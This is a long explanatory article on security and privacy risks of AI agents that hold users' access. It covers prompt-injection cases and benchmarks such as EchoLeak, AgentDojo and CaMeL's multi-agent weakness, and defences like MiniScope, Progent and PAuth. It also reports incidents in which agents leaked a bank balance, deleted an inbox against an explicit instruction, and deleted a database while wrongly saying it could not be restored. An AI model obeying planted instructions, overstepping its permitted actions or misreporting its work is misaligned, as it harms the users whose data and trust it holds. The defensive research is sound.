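Copilot couldn't send email by itself, but its answer could make the employee's software send private data to an outside server as soon as the answer appeared. Researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw because the employee didn't have to open the hostile email or click on anything, though they still had to use Copilot.

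Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. In May, before the public disclosure on 11 June, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

With the EchoLeak attack, researchers showed that a widely used assistant could leak data even without a sending tool. Microsoft had built several defences against this kind of attack, and the researchers found a way past each one. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI product in real use, which slightly overstates it, since only researchers are known to have carried out the attack.

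Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. They acknowledge that Copilot might then miss relevant information.

### Early tests of resistance

Researchers measure an agent's resistance by giving it a task, placing a hostile instruction in the material it has to read, and checking whether it carries the instruction out. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, became a standard test of this kind. It has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its 629 security tests pair these tasks with attackers' goals. After each test, a program checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the attacker succeeded.

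OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out the attacker's instruction in 47.7% of tests when the hostile text used a standard warning that correctly named both the user and the model. Choosing the most effective of four wordings for each task raised the success rate by another 10%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

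One simple defence reduced the rate for GPT-4o to 7.5%. The model chose the tools it would need before it read any outside text, and it couldn't use any others afterwards. If Ana asked for a summary, it could keep the tool for reading email and remove the one for sending. This works well when the user's task only involves reading and the attacker's requires sending. It can't help when both tasks need the same tools, which was true of 17% of the tests, or when the agent has to read something before it can choose its tools.

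AgentDojo used a few standard attacks, whereas Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge invited the public to attack a simulated email assistant. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants wrote emails to a fictional user, who then asked the assistant to summarize recent messages or answer a question about a project. The attacker had to make the assistant send an email with specified contents to a specified address. In two of the four levels, the user only wanted a summary, but the assistant still had a tool for sending email.

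The organisers protected the assistant with several defences, including programs that tried to detect hostile emails. Most attempts in the first phase failed at one stage or another:

| Stage | Emails remaining |
|---|---|
| Participants submitted an email | 371,000 |
| The assistant retrieved it | 362,000 |
| The defences didn't detect it | 180,000 |
| The assistant tried to send a message | 7,200 |
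| It used the right address | 6,100 |
| It also used the right contents | 3,000 |

Only about 0.8% of the attempts succeeded from start to finish. Attackers faced a trade-off, because the defences were more likely to catch emails that made the assistant try to send something.

Persistence still helped some teams. About one in six of those that tried to steal a profit forecast from a system using GPT-4o-mini and all the defences at once eventually succeeded. The organisers then strengthened the defences for a second phase, and no team beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini, but that phase tested only requests for summaries.

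The researchers later replayed attacks from the challenge, unchanged, against other models. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 22.8% of the time against GPT-5. On several older benchmarks of AI agents, GPT-5 had followed at most 0.2% of the attacks. A model that resists nearly all standard attacks can therefore be much more vulnerable to emails written by inventive people.

### Results from 2026

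By September 2026, the best models resisted most of the attacks in a much harder test. The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents. From these, it selected 1,804 attacks that worked against several models and built a benchmark with 37 scenarios, covering tools, programming and control of a computer screen. Anthropic reports how likely an attacker was to succeed within 1, 10 or 15 attempts:

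| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published these figures about its own product. The Claude models ran without their special protection against prompt injection, while the other companies' models may have had some.

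The kind of access an agent had affected how often attacks succeeded. Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in the scenarios where it worked through tools, as Ana's assistant does when it calls her mail service. When it controlled a screen with a mouse and keyboard, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts. VentureBeat reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted 200 attempts in a programming test, but when it operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. That figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

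Scores also depend heavily on the attacks in the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September figure was 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Anthropic also changed which other safeguards were active, so the new attacks may not explain the whole difference.

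A fixed set of attacks can also miss what a determined attacker would do. Anthropic therefore used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 programming scenarios it would later attack. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. Without extra safeguards, 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and it succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Safeguards that inspect incoming text reduced the rate to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

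Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real life, because an attacker wouldn't normally know the exact task or get so many attempts unnoticed. All the successful attacks came in answers from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety filter blocks Fable 5.1. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. But users of the product get both models, so the combined result is a better measure of the product's safety.

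An independent experiment came closer to Ana's situation. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) challenged the public to email an assistant called Fiu and make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none got the secret. Fiu used Opus 4.6 and had only a few lines of instructions about prompt injection.

This result would put the success rate below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence, only if the emails were independent attempts. They weren't, because Irarrázaval at first gave Fiu several at a time, and obvious attacks made it suspicious of the rest. After about 500 emails, it noted that the volume suggested a security exercise. It also had instructions not to reply, so attackers couldn't learn from its answers. Irarrázaval thinks an exchange of 20 emails would be more dangerous than 20 separate attempts. Ana's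 assistant would see a hostile message among ordinary ones, without the many other attacks that made Fiu suspicious.

### Why a low success rate still matters

Anyone who knows Ana's address can try more than once. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, so *p* is 0.001. With 100 hostile emails, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With 1,000 emails, it is about 63%.

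These figures probably overstate the danger to one person, because attempts against the same target aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model that make this clear:

| Attempts | Predicted, if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Attacks seem to fail nearly every time in some situations and succeed quickly in others. If Ana's assistant withstands the first 50 emails, it is probably in a situation where attacks usually fail, so the next 50 are less likely to work. A flood of messages may also attract attention. Google suspended Fiu's account for three days after thousands of emails arrived.

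An attacker can avoid both problems by sending one email to each of 1,000 people. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, one assistant would obey on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the assistants all use the same model, the successes may cluster, with most emails working on no assistants and an occasional one working on dozens.

The true rate for ordinary hostile email could be higher or lower than 0.1%. Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked against several models, so a typical criminal's first attempt would probably succeed less often, though an attacker who practised on the same assistant could do better.

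The damage a successful attack can do matters as much as how likely the attack is to succeed. An assistant with Mail.Read and Mail.Send could send an attacker years of Ana's correspondence after obeying one email, and she can't control how many people write to her. She can choose a more resistant model, but the remaining risk depends on what the assistant can do once an attack works.

### Separating the plan from the emails

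Some researchers try to make an attack harmless even if the model follows the email's instructions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a group of defences that control an agent's tool calls instead of relying on the model to recognise hostile text. One of the best known is CaMeL, which uses one model to plan the task and another to read the emails.

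CaMeL builds on an earlier idea of Willison's, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) describes. A *privileged* model makes the plan and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, while a *quarantined* model reads that text but can't call any tools. CaMeL adds a program that carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarise this week's email about the Lisbon project and send the summary to Tom. CaMeL would handle her request in five steps:

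1. The privileged model reads Ana's request and a description of the available tools. It doesn't see any of her emails.
2. It writes a short program that sets out the whole task.
3. CaMeL runs the program and retrieves the emails, but doesn't show them to the privileged model.
4. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns a summary.
5. Before CaMeL sends the summary, it checks the origin of the text and the address against the company's security rules.

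The program might look like this in simplified form:

```python
emails = search_mail(topic="Lisbon", since="Monday")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_mail(to="tom@company.example", body=summary)
```

Suppose one of the emails contains an instruction to forward Ana's contract to a stranger. The quarantined model might follow it, but has no tool for finding or sending the contract. The privileged model never receives the instruction. Only one step in the program sends anything, and its recipient is Tom.

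*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee *control-flow integrity*. The emails can affect which planned steps the agent takes, for instance if Ana asks it to write to Tom only when there is bad news, but they can't add a step to the plan.

CaMeL partly solves the problem that Hardy identified. An ordinary assistant can't reliably keep Ana's instructions apart from a stranger's, just as the compiler couldn't keep its two sources of authority apart. CaMeL separates the instructions by letting only Ana's request determine the plan.

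The security rules in the fifth step address a different danger, that the plan itself would send private data to the wrong person. If Ana asks the assistant to reply to everyone who wrote about the project, a stranger might be among the recipients. A rule could block any message containing private information that the recipient isn't allowed to read. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a general limit on which services a program may use. If such a limit allows email, an attacker can still use email to steal data.

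CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the summary is true. A hostile email could make the quarantined model write that the client has cancelled the project, and CaMeL would send Tom the false summary as planned. Debenedetti and colleagues give a similar example, in which a hotel's listing makes an agent recommend that hotel. Separating the plan from the data doesn't prevent these attacks, because the attacker can change the answer without changing the plan.

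Small leaks may also remain. If the assistant emails Tom only when the news is bad, anyone who sees whether it sent a message learns something about Ana's mail. Garby notes that most systems of this kind tolerate a leak of at least one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Designers often relax the guarantee further to keep a system usable, and Garby argues that reviewers should examine those exceptions closely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticizes the language used for the plans, a restricted form of Python, because some of its features make it hard to prove where information can go. The paper proposes a simpler language designed for security.

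The main drawback is that some tasks become harder or impossible. Ana might ask her assistant to do whatever Tom requests in his latest email. The privileged model can't plan this, because it isn't allowed to read Tom's request. An ordinary assistant could handle it easily but would also be easier to attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the original CaMeL's drop in completed tasks on AgentDojo as comparatively modest.

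They also found that the guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another. In their experiment, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. All three agents used CaMeL with GPT-5.2, but without extra security rules. The researchers placed a hostile instruction in the database.

The first two agents treated the instruction as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent then sent the notification agent a request that included the summary, with the hostile instruction still in it. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it added a step to its plan and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The same thing could happen if Ana's assistant passed text from her inbox to a travel agent or a calendar agent.

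Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a version of CaMeL called multi-CaMeL, in which agents send each other instructions and untrusted data separately, so the receiving agent can plan from the instructions without reading the data. They tested it with five models on an extended version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL individually, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

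Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models and tended to shrink as models became more capable. On the benchmark, its advantage over individual CaMeL was only 0.2 percentage points. The attack through the job database is better evidence of that advantage, because an attacker who knows about the weakness between agents can target it directly.

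## How does inherited access cause harm when nobody is attacking?

An agent can cause harm without an attacker by giving the wrong people information that it is allowed to read, or by taking an action that its permissions allow but its user didn't want. As with prompt injection, the services involved receive only valid requests, so their permission checks don't prevent the harm.

### Bank balances in a company channel

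In October 2026, the technology founder Shane Mac wrote that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances in his company's Slack, "As me". *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the post as a "monthly financial audit" sent to the executives' channel. It itemised Mac's spending on a home gym in a barn, including the septic tank drains. When Mac complained, the agent offered to delete the post, but that would not undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read it.

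Mac was not a careless beginner. According to Mixergy's *Convos*, he founded XMTP, the protocol behind a chat app for running AI agents.

The agent was one of several "Bots" he ran through Grok Bot, an assistant from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Business Insider reported that the agent had read-only access to his bank. It couldn't move his money, but it could post his balance because it could read the balance and write in Slack.

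*Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to Mac's agents sharing one cloud computer. According to xAI's product guide, *Use the computer and apps*, all of a user's Bots share the computer's files, browser sessions and command-line credentials. Every Bot can also use any app the user connects. The Slack app posts as the user, so once it is connected, a Bot set up to watch a bank account can also message coworkers under the user's name.

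| Step | What the service can check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the balance | The bank checks whether this connection may read the account | Allowed |
| The agent posts in the executives' channel | Slack checks whether Mac may post there | Allowed |
| The balance moves from the bank to the channel | Neither service can see both ends | No check |

The number of possible leaks grows quickly as people connect more services. If an agent can read from *m* places and write to *n*, information can move along *m* × *n* routes. Suppose Ana's assistant can read her mail, calendar, files and bank account, and can write by email or calendar invitation. That makes eight routes. If she connects Slack only for posting, she adds four more, including one from her bank account to her colleagues.

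xAI's guide adds that the Bots use connected apps without ever receiving the OAuth tokens, but this made no difference to Mac, whose agent used its connections in the ordinary way.

xAI was already warning users in August not to put a login on the shared computer if any of their Bots shouldn't use it. xAI's *Frequently asked questions* puts it more bluntly: "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary." But the design invites the mistake. Each Bot has its own role, conversations and screen, so a user could easily take the finance Bot for a separate employee with separate keys.

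The product separates users from one another. Each person has a different computer, and a Bot that belongs to a colleague's team must ask before it uses someone's accounts. Mac's bank and Slack accounts both belonged to Mac, so these protections didn't separate them.

In Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, agents in shared channels instead use accounts that an administrator sets up and that belong to the workspace. An agent limited to those accounts couldn't have reached Mac's bank.

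### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that an agent had deleted mail from her inbox without her approval. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on a Mac mini at her home. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, so she connected her main one. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes her screenshot, in which the agent says it plans to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a list to keep. Yue couldn't stop it by messaging it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

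The probable cause was *context compaction*. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter summary. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the larger inbox triggered compaction, and the summary left out Yue's instruction. The agent still had its main task of clearing out the mail.

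Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* suggests that a trace of the order survived. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* suggests that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the test inbox. Both explanations fit what Yue described, but the evidence comes from her own posts, and TechCrunch couldn't independently verify the incident.

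The lasting damage is also uncertain. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident list, classifies the deletion as harm to property. If the agent only moved the messages to the bin, as the word "trash" suggests, Yue may have been able to restore them.

Yue's instruction existed only as text in the model's context. Her mail service had no record of it, and the agent still had permission to delete email. After the incident, the agent wrote the rule into a memory file, which compaction does not alter. The rule is now less likely to be lost, but the model still has to follow it. Read-only access, which did not protect Mac, would have prevented this deletion and still let the agent make its suggestions.

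The weeks of success on the test inbox were weaker evidence than they seemed. Suppose the trial lasted 21 days without a mistake, and each day carried the same independent risk. A failure rate of up to about 13% a day would still be consistent with that record at 95% confidence. The test inbox was also too small to trigger the problem.

In a similar but better-confirmed case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent had wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Replit then began to separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin, like Yue, had relied on an instruction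 to restrain an agent whose permissions still allowed what the instruction prohibited.

### What makes a disclosure wrong?

Mac is allowed to see his bank balance and to post whatever he likes in the executives' channel. A rule that explains why the post still breached privacy has to consider where the information came from and where it went. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

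*Contextual integrity* describes each flow by five parameters:

| Parameter | Mac checks his account | The agent posts the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | Mac | Mac |
| Sender | The bank | The agent, under Mac's name |
| Recipient | Mac | The company's executives |
| Type of information | Balances and spending | Balances and spending |
| Terms of the transfer | Confidential, for the customer's use | None that Mac had agreed to |

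Changing one parameter can make an information flow acceptable. If the audit had covered the company's accounts instead of Mac's, posting it to the executives every month would have been ordinary good practice. The agent's error was mechanically small, since the document and the channel were each plausible but didn't belong together.

OAuth can't express most of this, because neither a scope nor a token specifies who the agent may share information with afterwards, or on what terms. Sensitivity labels come closer because they stay with a document, but they work only if someone applies them and software enforces them, as the Copilot label fault showed.

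The theory is harder to apply than the table suggests. Few people write down the norms of their workplace or family, and reasonable colleagues may disagree about them. Established norms can also be bad, such as keeping pay secret from underpaid employees. And people have had little time to develop norms about what one of a person's agents may tell another. But the theory does identify what an agent would need to know, and researchers have used it to build tests.

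### Testing assistants against privacy norms

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to tell her team that she will be away on Thursday. Her calendar entry for that day reads "oncology, 10:00". The assistant needs the entry to write the message, but it should leave out the reason for her absence. Tests of contextual integrity use problems like this, in which none of the text is hostile and the assistant is allowed to read all of it.

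An early study, *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time in contexts where people wouldn't, and ChatGPT did so 57% of the time.

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models' actions as well as their answers to questions about privacy. It turned each of 493 privacy norms into a short story, then into a simulated record of an agent using tools such as email and a calendar. The model had to take the final step, usually by writing a message. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 25.68% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.69%, even with instructions to protect privacy. The models did much better when asked directly whether a disclosure was acceptable, which shows that they could often identify the norms they broke while carrying out the task.

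That gap suggests having the model apply the norm before it writes. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a checker that first lists the information flows in a task and evaluates each one. The checker reduced leak rates from 33.06% to 8.32% for GPT-4o and from 36.08% to 7.30% for DeepSeek-R1, while the assistants remained about as helpful as before.

*CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, is a more recent test that comes closer to an assistant that knows its user well. It uses fictional users with more than 100 personal details each. A detail might be essential to one task but inappropriate in another, as Ana's diagnosis would be if her insurer needed it but it also appeared in a note to her team. The worst of the leading models wrongly disclosed up to 69% of the details.

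GPT-5 did far better on a single task but worse as the work accumulated:

| GPT-5's work | Details wrongly disclosed |
|---|---|
| 1 task | 0.1% |
| 40 tasks | 9.6% |
| 40 tasks, each run five times | 25.1% |

The last row shows that GPT-5 leaked different details when it repeated identical tasks, so checking an assistant's answer once reveals little about what it will disclose next time. Telling the models to be careful didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing. An assistant that shares nothing couldn't write Ana's insurance letter, even though it would pass a leak test.

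The tests deliberately use situations that can lead a model to reveal too much, while most of Ana's requests involve nothing sensitive, so these percentages don't show how often this would happen in ordinary office work. The tests are more useful for comparing models and for showing that an agent with permission to read something shouldn't always repeat it.

### Why people with the same access do this less often

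Executive assistants have long had access to their employers' mail and bank statements, and they seldom share the statements with the whole management team. But people do make such mistakes, and emails sent to the wrong recipient are regularly among the most common data breaches that organisations report to Britain's privacy regulator. It is plausible that people make fewer of these mistakes per task than agents do, but the incidents above don't measure this.

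One likely reason is that a person remembers where information came from. Someone who has just logged in to Mac's bank knows that the figures are personal and remembers this while writing the report. An agent may find the same figures in a shared file with nothing to indicate their source. People also remember warnings. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine review, so it read all the computer's stored settings and exposed working passwords. It repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions, whereas a human reviewer would probably have changed their habits after the first warning. The account appears to draw on NordLayer, a security vendor, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

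People also hesitate when they are unsure. A new human assistant who had forgotten whether Yue wanted to approve deletions would probably ask before emptying her inbox, for fear of the consequences of a mistake. A few such questions a week barely inconvenience an employer. Developers have less reason to want this hesitation in an agent, since people buy agents to avoid being asked.

Speed may matter as much as judgement. If a person took five seconds to delete each email, 200 would take nearly 17 minutes, and Yue could have phoned after the first few. An agent can delete all 200 with one command. It can also do this at night, when Ana wouldn't see the first mistake until the agent had made the rest.

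### How much do more capable models help?

Better models should reduce some of these errors considerably. A model that can hold more text needs compaction less often, and one that summarises well is less likely to omit the sentence that forbids deletion. Avoiding the mistake in Mac's case required no subtle knowledge of his colleagues. Almost any recent model, if asked directly, could explain why a personal bank balance doesn't belong in a company channel.

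According to xAI, though, Grok Bot chooses a model for each task, sometimes from another company, and doesn't show the user which one it used. It would be wrong to blame his leak on an outdated model without knowing which model was involved.

The benefit of a more reliable model also depends on whether people respond by giving it more work. Suppose an assistant makes one serious mistake in 1,000 tasks and Ana gives it 20 tasks every working day. That is about 5,000 tasks a year, so she should expect five serious mistakes. With a model ten times as reliable, she should expect one every two years, but if she also gave it ten times as much work, she should still expect five a year. Yue gave her agent a larger inbox because it had done well with a small one.

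Some errors happen because the assistant lacks information that no model has. Ana may have told her manager, but not her team, about her illness in a conversation that wasn't recorded in her mail or calendar. A very capable assistant could recognise that it doesn't know who has heard, and would then have to leave the illness out or ask her.

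## Can the agent be given only the access that a task needs?

Developers can give an agent much less access than it usually holds, but they can seldom match its access exactly to a task, because the agent works out what it needs as it goes. For a closer match, either someone must know more about the task in advance or the agent must stop and ask more often.

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It therefore applies to an agent that loses track of an instruction as well as one that an attacker has misled.

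Ana's summary looks like an easy case, since the assistant needs to read only about 60 messages. But if she writes, "Do whatever Tom asks in his latest email," nobody can list the permissions needed until the assistant has read it, because Tom might want a meeting, a file or a payment. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that a token's contents stay fixed after the sign-in system issues it, while an agent can come up with actions that nobody anticipated when defining the scopes.

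### Separate scopes for reading, drafting and sending

Ana's assistant needs only Mail.Read for the weekly summary. With only that permission, it couldn't email her contract to a stranger or delete her mail, as Yue's agent deleted Yue's. But read-only access to Mac's bank didn't protect him. A thief who stole the token from Ana's assistant could also still read 39,500 of her messages.

Developers don't always take even this step. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for other services with the smallest set that their tools needed. Six of the nine connections requested more access than the tools needed. ChatGPT advertised read-only access to Gmail and Google Calendar, but its permissions also let it change and delete messages and events. The Gmail permissions covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. Claude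 requested nothing extra for Gmail, but an optional Google Drive permission let it change and delete files.

Some tasks have no single smallest permission to request. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, and counted one set of permissions as smaller than another only if the second allowed everything the first did. On Microsoft Graph, 30–33% of tasks had two or more minimal choices that couldn't be ranked, compared with 3.2% on Google's services. For example, a program that reads project details in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, can use a permission that covers 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only permission that covers 565. A company that fears damage to its data would prefer the read-only permission, while one that fears leaks might prefer the other. Xu built the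 tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't measure how often real agents face such a choice.

AI models are fairly good at choosing permissions from a list. In Xu's tests, six leading models picked a minimal option in 99% of 1,708 decisions, although in 22.1% another option was at least as good on every measure of risk. They seem less careful while carrying out a task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

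### Asking for permissions when a task needs them

The Model Context Protocol recommends *incremental consent*. Ana would approve Mail.Read when she set up the summary, and the assistant would ask for access to her calendar only if she wanted a meeting briefing. Xu's results suggest that planning ahead would rarely reduce the access granted. In about 99% of 23,448 workflows on Google's services, choosing the smallest permission at each step led to the same total access as considering the whole job at once.

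Incremental consent would have denied the assistant access to the old pay review until Ana asked for something that required her files. After that, the assistant could keep the file permission for every later task. *CreepScope* (2026), which studies permissions that outlast their use, distinguishes authorising each call correctly from maintaining least privilege over time.

MiniScope, a system from Zhu and colleagues, can limit an agent's permissions to a single session. The agent first submits a plan listing the operations it intends to use. A solver works out the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan, and MiniScope asks the user to approve any that the agent lacks. The user can allow them once, for this session, or always, or can refuse. The agent never receives the user's real credentials, because MiniScope checks each call and adds the credentials itself, only if the call is within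 the approved scopes.

Suppose the assistant, while preparing the summary, reads a hostile email that contains an instruction to delete messages. Deleting messages requires another scope, so MiniScope would ask Ana for permission, and she would probably refuse. But if she had already let the assistant send mail during that session, the email could make it write to a stranger without a new prompt. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't stop attacks that stay within the approved scopes.

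MiniScope adds little delay. For tasks that involved several applications, it increased the response time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, compared with 20.50 seconds when an AI model chose the permissions. The confirmation prompts could be more of a nuisance. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of the requests, depending on how cautious they were.

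### Requests that name particular messages

An ordinary mail scope can't express "this week's messages", but a *Rich Authorization Request* can. The IETF published this OAuth extension in 2023 as RFC 9396. It lets an application send a structured description of the access it wants. An invented request for Ana's summary might look like this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "mail_access",
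    "locations": ["https://mail.example"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "received_from": "2026-11-30",
    "received_to": "2026-12-06",
    "exclude_labels": ["Confidential"]
  }]
}
```

The standard supplies general fields such as `type`, `locations` and `actions`. The mail service would have to define and enforce the fields for dates and labels.

If Ana's 40,000 messages arrived evenly over ten years, she would get about 77 a week. The assistant, or anyone who stole its token, could then read about 77 messages instead of 39,500. A hostile email couldn't make the assistant find a contract from last spring, but could still make it misuse anything that had arrived that week.

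Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that such requests don't suit agents. A request can specify a payment of $100 to Bob, but it can't specify a quarter of the user's bank balance, because nobody knows that amount until the agent looks it up. Every call would need its own request, and the user would again have to confirm each step. This objection is strong for tasks in which one step depends on another, but it matters much less for the weekly summary, because Ana knows which dates it should cover before the assistant starts.

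### Tokens that last for one task

If the summary takes five minutes, a token that expires when the summary is done works for only 0.05% of the week, while a refresh token lets the assistant read Ana's mail at any time. Ibrahim and Li would add other conditions to a delegation, such as allowing the agent to read an employee's mailbox only from inside the company's network.

In the Drift thefts, the attacker exported data over ten days. Single-task tokens would soon have stopped working, unless the attacker could also obtain new ones. But expiry doesn't protect Ana from a hostile email that the assistant reads during those five minutes, and it wouldn't have helped Mac, whose agent posted the audit while it was working.

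### Checking every tool call

Software can also examine each call before it reaches the service, including details such as an email's recipient. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three frameworks for building agents. By default, the frameworks controlled which tools an agent had but not what it did with them, so an assistant with a tool for sending email could send anything to anyone.

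For Ana's summary, the rules might allow searches for messages received since Monday and block everything else. Writing rules like these for every request could take her longer than reading her mail. In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues have an AI model write the rules from the user's request. Ordinary software then blocks any tool call that the rules don't allow.

As the agent learns more about the task, the model can propose new rules. A solver compares the set of calls that the old rules allow, A(P), with the set that the new rules allow, A(P′):

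- If **A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**, the new rules allow nothing extra and take effect automatically.
- Otherwise, they allow at least one new call and need approval.

Progent can therefore handle Ana's request to do whatever Tom asks, which CaMeL can't plan. At first, the assistant can only look for Tom's email. If Tom wants a meeting, the model proposes access to the calendar, and the solver sends the proposal for approval. A stranger's email might trick the model into proposing a rule that lets the assistant forward the contract, but that rule would need approval too.

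Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o and automatically approved every proposed rule update, to simulate a careless user. Even so, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded only 1.0% of the time, down from 39.9% without Progent. The rate was 2.5% with the initial rules alone and 0% when a security-conscious person reviewed the proposed updates. Only 6% of the updates needed approval. On another benchmark, Progent with automatic approval reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent.

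*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile material could make Progent loosen its rules during an update. The solver would flag the looser rules, but someone would still have to reject them. The paper also notes that Progent doesn't protect an agent's text output, so a hostile email could still make Ana's summary false.

Sharma and colleagues go further with a system called PAuth, which checks the exact values in each call. Each service receives the user's signed request, and an AI model translates it into a short program. The service uses this program to work out which calls to expect. Services also sign the values they return, so the agent can't alter them. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account, and Citi reports a balance of $400. Chase will accept a payment of $100 to Citi,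 but will ask Ana about a payment of $101 or a payment to anyone else.

The researchers made 634 calls that departed from users' requests, and PAuth stopped all of them. It also completed all 100 legitimate tasks without interruption when the requests gave every detail. With the original, sometimes vaguer wording, it completed 71 and asked the user about the rest. PAuth can't predict text that an AI model composes, so it would presumably ask Ana before her assistant emailed a summary to Tom. It also sends the full request to every service, which might give her bank more information than it needs.

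*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such systems by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they stop. The published results cover only parts of this:

| | MiniScope | Progent | PAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Scopes | Tools and the values in a call | The exact values in a call |
| What produces the rules | A solver, from the agent's plan | An AI model, from the request and later information | An AI model at each service, from the request |
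| What checks each call | Software between the agent and the service | Software between the agent and its tools | The service |
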